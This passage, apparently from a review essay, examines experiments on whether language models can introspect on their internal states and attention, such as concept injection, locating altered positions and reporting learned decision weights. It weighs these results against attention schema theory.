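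A schema could produce this error, but so could a simpler check of whether the model's earlier activity had made the word likely. The experiment also worked best at an earlier layer than the detection of injected thoughts did. Lindsey infers that different forms of introspection probably use different mechanisms. Claude may therefore have several specialised checks on its own activity rather than a general model of it.

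Lindsey also asked models to write a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The models' internal activity represented aquariums more strongly when they were told to think about them than when they were told not to, but it stayed above the baseline in both cases. This is close to attention in Graziano's sense, because an instruction strengthened one representation over others. Lindsey didn't ask the models how strongly they were thinking about aquariums. If a model told not to think about them had claimed that it wasn't, it would have been wrong, and the size of that error could have been compared with how far the representation stayed above the baseline.

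### Does "yes" mean that the model noticed something?

The blog post *Introspection or entropy?* argues that an injection might make a model say yes without the model registering anything about its own state. The post describes a repeat of the experiment with 14 open-weight models, meaning models whose internal numbers the developers have published. In that repeat, injections also pushed the models towards "yes" on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?"

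Lindsey had checked for this and found that Claude didn't say yes to unrelated questions more often after an injection. The author's answer is that a model can move a long way towards "yes" without saying it. Before choosing a word, a language model gives each option a score, called a logit. If the score for "yes" is d points below the score for "no", and these are the only options, the probability of "yes" is

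P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^d)

As an invented example, suppose the gap d is 12 for the question about the Earth and 2 for the question about injected thoughts. An injection that reduces d by 3 on both questions raises the probability of "yes" from 0.0006% to 0.012% for the Earth, and from 12% to 73% for the injected thought. Counting answers would show a large effect on the question about injected thoughts and none on the question about the Earth, although d changed by the same amount in both.

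The author therefore compared changes in the gap. Averaged over the 14 models, injections changed it no more for the question about thoughts than for the factual questions. The average difference was 0.013 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16. But the difference for individual models ranged from 4.14 points in one direction to 2.83 in the other, so some models did respond more to the question about thoughts.

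A second experiment tested whether the models could identify the injected concept. The author asked them whether they had an injected thought about oceans, after injecting either "oceans" or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades". No model leaned significantly more towards "yes" when the concept matched. The author proposes that the injection first makes the model less sure of "no", and that once the model has said "yes", the still-active injection makes it likely to name the concept.

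This explains the results for the open-weight models well, but those tests didn't include Claude. Lindsey also tried a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming to have noticed it. Claude Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. This counts against the idea that the model says yes in order to talk about the concept, but it doesn't rule out that the model became less confident in answering "no" in general.

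Singh and colleagues tested a related explanation, that models notice only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected into its internal states. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had shown the same pattern as Claude in the original task, often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers added a separate answer option for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

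This weakens the evidence that the models monitor their internal states, but it isn't evidence that they lack a schema. Whether someone persuades Bob to think only about apples or alters his brain so that he does, apples win the competition for his attention, and a schema that represents his attention as being on apples is correct. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could represent what is in a state without representing where it came from. Graziano does expect the schema to register whether a person directed their attention or something captured it, but that distinction is much coarser than the one between a prompt and an injection.

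### When the information never reaches the report

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, came closer to altering attention itself. Ferrara changed one part of a model's computation at a time, sometimes an attention head, and asked the model whether anything had changed. The study used eight open-weight models, all far smaller than the largest chatbots, and compared each altered run with an unaltered one.

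None of the models did better than chance. Ferrara scored them on the probability that, judging by the model's answers, a randomly chosen altered run looks more "changed" than an unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored 0.5007. The choice of component made no difference, including when it was an attention head.

A simple classifier reading the models' internal activity nonetheless detected the alteration 95.8% of the time in one model and 75.0% in another. Ferrara also tested a model that was trained to report this kind of change, and it correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. The task was therefore possible, and the ordinary models seem to have lacked a way to use information about their altered state in their answers.

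Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its confidence ratings were lower after an alteration. These ratings separated altered from unaltered runs with a score of 0.647. As in experiments on people, a graded question can detect an effect that a yes-or-no question misses, though a general disturbance could also lower confidence.

Ferrara's results show that these models lack general access to their own computation, but attention schema theory doesn't predict such access. A person can attend to an apple without being able to say whether a scientist has just interfered with one of their neurons. A schema would leave out the activity of a single attention head unless that activity mattered for control. Ferrara asked whether the computation had changed, but a better test of the theory would ask what the model was focusing on before and after the change.

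### Reporting where the change was

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could tell where a concept had been injected. The prompt contained ten labelled words or word fragments. They injected a concept at one of these, or at none, and the model had to answer with the label of the altered position or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model had no text of its own to draw on. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the positions. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

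| Model | Named the altered position | Answered "none" when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These models are about the same size as those that failed Ferrara's test. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model and kept the 300 concepts it located most accurately, so their figures measure performance under favourable conditions. Even if an injection makes a model more likely to say yes, that can't explain why it picks the fourth position over the ninth.

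This is the clearest case so far of models' reports following an internal change while the text stays the same. Two controls support this result. The models did worse than chance at naming the position when the injection was random numbers of the same overall size, so they weren't just detecting a large disturbance. Accuracy was also low when the text included the concept's name but nothing was injected.

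Zou and colleagues then found that one or two attention heads in each model, which they call router heads, help select the position. When a concept is injected, these heads take more information from the token just after the altered one. When the researchers redirected the router heads' attention to a different candidate, the models named that candidate more often than any other, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

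Here a model's report follows where some of its attention heads are attending, even when the experimenters have redirected them. But this looks like a direct readout, which would need no separate model of attention. The heads attend to a position and pass on what they find there, and the model names the position. When the experimenters redirect the heads, the report is wrong about the injection but right about where the heads are attending, so whether it counts as an error depends on what it is supposed to describe.

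A separate group of 32 heads, the gate heads, affects whether the model names any position. When Zou and colleagues reset these heads to their activity in a run without an injection, the model more often answered "none", meaning no change, even if the router heads still carried the location of the change. This resembles blindsight, though the parallel would be closer if the model still chose the right position when "none" was not an option.

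Resetting the gate heads is also the closest these experiments come to disrupting a suspected attention schema. It impairs the reports, but Zou and colleagues didn't test whether it made the models worse at controlling their attention. The gate heads could therefore be part of a schema or only part of the mechanism that produces the reports.

The balance between missed and invented positions again depended on incidental details. When nothing had changed and the labels were digits in order, Llama correctly answered "none" in 70% of trials. With the same digits in a random order, it did so in only 13% and named a position in the rest. A schema's threshold for registering attention shouldn't depend on the order of the labels.

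### When the text is enough

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, claimed more broadly that models can to some extent monitor and control their own activity. In one test, the researchers recorded a model's activity as it read short descriptions of good and bad behaviour, and sorted the descriptions into two groups according to that activity. The model saw some examples with their group labels, then had to predict the labels of new descriptions. Predicting them correctly seemed to require access to its own activity.

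Singh and colleagues ran their check with classifiers that receive only the input, and these predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. They also made a version in which the labels depended on an arbitrary pattern in the model's activity, unrelated to the meaning of the text. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), who had asked models to predict how strongly they held a belief when the prompt contradicted it, for example by saying that the capital of France was Rome. On one measure with three levels, Llama 3-70B predicted the right level 46% of the time. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time.

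These experiments fail the test for internal access, so the models could have inferred their reports from text. The test with arbitrary patterns is weaker evidence against attention schema theory than against the general claim that language models monitor themselves. An arbitrary pattern in a language model's activity would be useless for steering attention, so a simplified model of attention should leave it out. We would therefore expect the language model to fail to predict the labels whether or not it has an attention schema.

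### Training models to report on their own processing

Ferrara's trained model shows that a network can learn to report on itself. Geiping (2026) studied this in much more detail in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, using facts that an observer can check. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. Geiping trained several models to answer questions such as which expert a layer's router had ranked highest for the word "cat". One model had 256 experts per layer, so a guess would be right less than 1% of the time.

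The training uses the model's current state as the correct answer, read from the same run in which the model responds, because training changes the routing. A model trained on old records could succeed only by memorising which experts usually go with which words. Geiping's models mostly gave the current answer even where it differed from the earlier one. They also learned to name the tokens they had ranked most likely to come next, but they couldn't learn to report the leading expert's share of the routing weight.

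Some of the tests changed the routing without changing the text. When two experts are almost tied, processing several texts together instead of one at a time can cause small rounding differences that alter the routing. The trained model could name one of the two tied experts, but couldn't identify which one the router had chosen. When Geiping changed the routing directly, models did better than chance, except when a completely random expert replaced the leading one.

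These results are evidence that a trained model has some internal access to its routing, but they reveal little about whether models form a schema on their own. The training rewarded exact answers and gave the models no reason to simplify. Accurate reports after this training show what a model can learn to read, while wrong ones, such as those about routing shares, may only mean that the question was too hard.

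Geiping compares this ability to proprioception, the sense of where one's body is, and compares the trained route between internal state and answer to the receptors that signal how far a muscle has stretched. Those receptors supply information to the body schema but aren't the schema itself, so the comparison includes no counterpart to the schema. Geiping's definition of proprioception doesn't require any particular route from the state to the report, so a direct readout would satisfy it.

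The models also had no task that the new information could help them do better, so the experiment doesn't test control. Attention schema research would also suggest a side effect that Geiping didn't find. Farrell and colleagues thought that a network might become more regular when it learned to predict its own attention, but Geiping's simple classifiers could read the models' internal states about equally well before and after training.

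As a side effect of the training, the models less often misdescribed themselves as having human attributes, such as the ability to scratch their heads. They had presumably picked up such claims from human writing, so training on checkable facts seems able to weaken this kind of imitation. But this doesn't show that any remaining talk of an inner life comes from a model of attention.

Descriptions of a model's internal states can be false even when the training that produces them depends on those states. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a method that uses two modified copies of a language model. One describes an internal state in English, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt state and the original. Šekrst and Geld point out that a description can therefore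 identify a state well enough to rebuild it while misdescribing what the state does. For example, a description might say that a model believes it is being tested when the state only registers that the prompt looks artificial.

A separate network writes these descriptions, so their errors aren't errors in a model's reports of its own focus. But the argument has the same structure as Graziano's case that a model can be useful though inaccurate. The English also comes partly from training that keeps the descriptions readable, so human ways of talking can enter a report through that training too.

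### Reported and actual weights

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) came closest to comparing models' reports of their focus with measurements of their processing. They trained language models to make choices using randomly generated weights, which the models could not guess by common sense, and then asked how heavily they had weighted each feature. According to Singh and colleagues, the models reported their weights accurately. However, Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have drawn on stored knowledge about themselves without monitoring their decisions as they made them.

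Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same design with open-weight models. Each model learned to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. One was Gregor Samsa, who had hidden preferences about five features of washing machines. The training data showed only which of two machines Gregor would choose. The researchers used the model's choices to work out how much weight it actually gave each feature, and separately asked it to report those weights as numbers from −100 to 100.

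The largest model, Qwen3-32B, learned to make choices that followed the intended weights before it accurately reported the weights it was using. After 1,000 steps of training, the correlation between the intended weights and the weights behind the model's choices was 0.82, but the correlation between those actual weights and the reported ones was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had received no training in reporting.

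The researchers then trained small add-on sets of weights for new characters, on top of the model from either the early or the late stage. This produced 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the add-on contributed to the choices and to the reports. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, where 1 would mean that the patterns were the same.

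The accurate reports therefore seem to share more of their causes with the decisions. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the model's behaviour on the other task returned. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same amount of behaviour. The groups' similarity scores overlap enough that a low score doesn't show that an individual model reports inaccurately.

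Decisions and reports would be expected to share computation if a schema guided both, but also if the reports were a direct readout. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that reports improve once training stores the preferences early enough in the network for its existing language abilities to use them. In support of this, they found that a 14-billion-parameter model reported more accurately when they trained only its first 10 to 20 layers than when they trained all 40. On this account, the reports describe the decision well because they use the same stored preferences, which seems more like a readout than a separate internal model.

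The reports also concern Gregor's weight on noise, which stays the same from one choice to the next, whereas an attention schema has to track attention as it moves. If an unusual price drew the model's focus in one decision, a correct report of Gregor's usual weights would not include that.

Correlation, the researchers' main measure, can't show whether the errors follow a pattern. In this invented example, both reports have a correlation of 0.97 with the actual weights.

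| Feature | Actual weight | Report that rounds to 100, 0 or −100 | Report with scattered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spin speed | 70 | 100 | 50 |
| Warranty | 20 | 0 | 45 |
| Noise | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Price | −60 | −100 | −50 |

A simplified model could produce the error in the rounded report, which keeps the features that matter and drops the rest, but the scattered errors follow no such rule. Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24 reports for each character, which should remove much of the random error and make such a rule easier to find.

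Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well, but the weights they reported were noticeably opposed to the actual ones. The researchers can't explain this. The weights were random, so guesses based on common sense shouldn't be consistently reversed. Reliably reversed reports would require some access to the weights, just as correct reports do. But reversing a preference doesn't simplify it, and it is hard to see how doing so would help a model control anything. Networks can evidently make systematic errors about themselves for reasons unrelated to a schema.

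### Asking about attention can change it

None of these experiments combines asking a model which words it is focusing on, measuring the influence of those words in the same run, and looking for a pattern in the errors. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, measured transformer attention during a form of introspection, but didn't ask the models to describe that attention. They gave Qwen3-32B ethical dilemmas and asked it, without reasoning in writing, either to answer or to predict what it would choose after thinking the problem through.

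Asking the model for a prediction spread its attention over more of the text at one layer near the end of the network. When the researchers transferred this broader pattern into the runs with immediate answers, it accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the two kinds of answer. They suggest that broader attention lets the model consider the dilemma more carefully.

Asking a model about its focus can change that focus, which complicates any comparison between focus reports and processing. A model might focus on one word while answering, then spread its attention over five when asked what it is focusing on. If it reports five words, the report is accurate for the moment of reporting but not for the original answer. An experimenter who measured attention only in the original run would count this as a mistake and might take it for evidence of an attention schema. Geiping avoided one version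 of this problem by taking the correct answer from the run in which the model gave its report, although the questions concerned tokens earlier in the conversation.

Normandale and colleagues say that the largest models already show some ability to observe and control their attention, such as by shifting it when there is noise in their internal states. They give this as a reason to build their proposed test of whether self-reports are true. But a model could correct for noise without being able to describe its attention, just as Piefke and colleagues' agent kept its window on the ball without producing any language.
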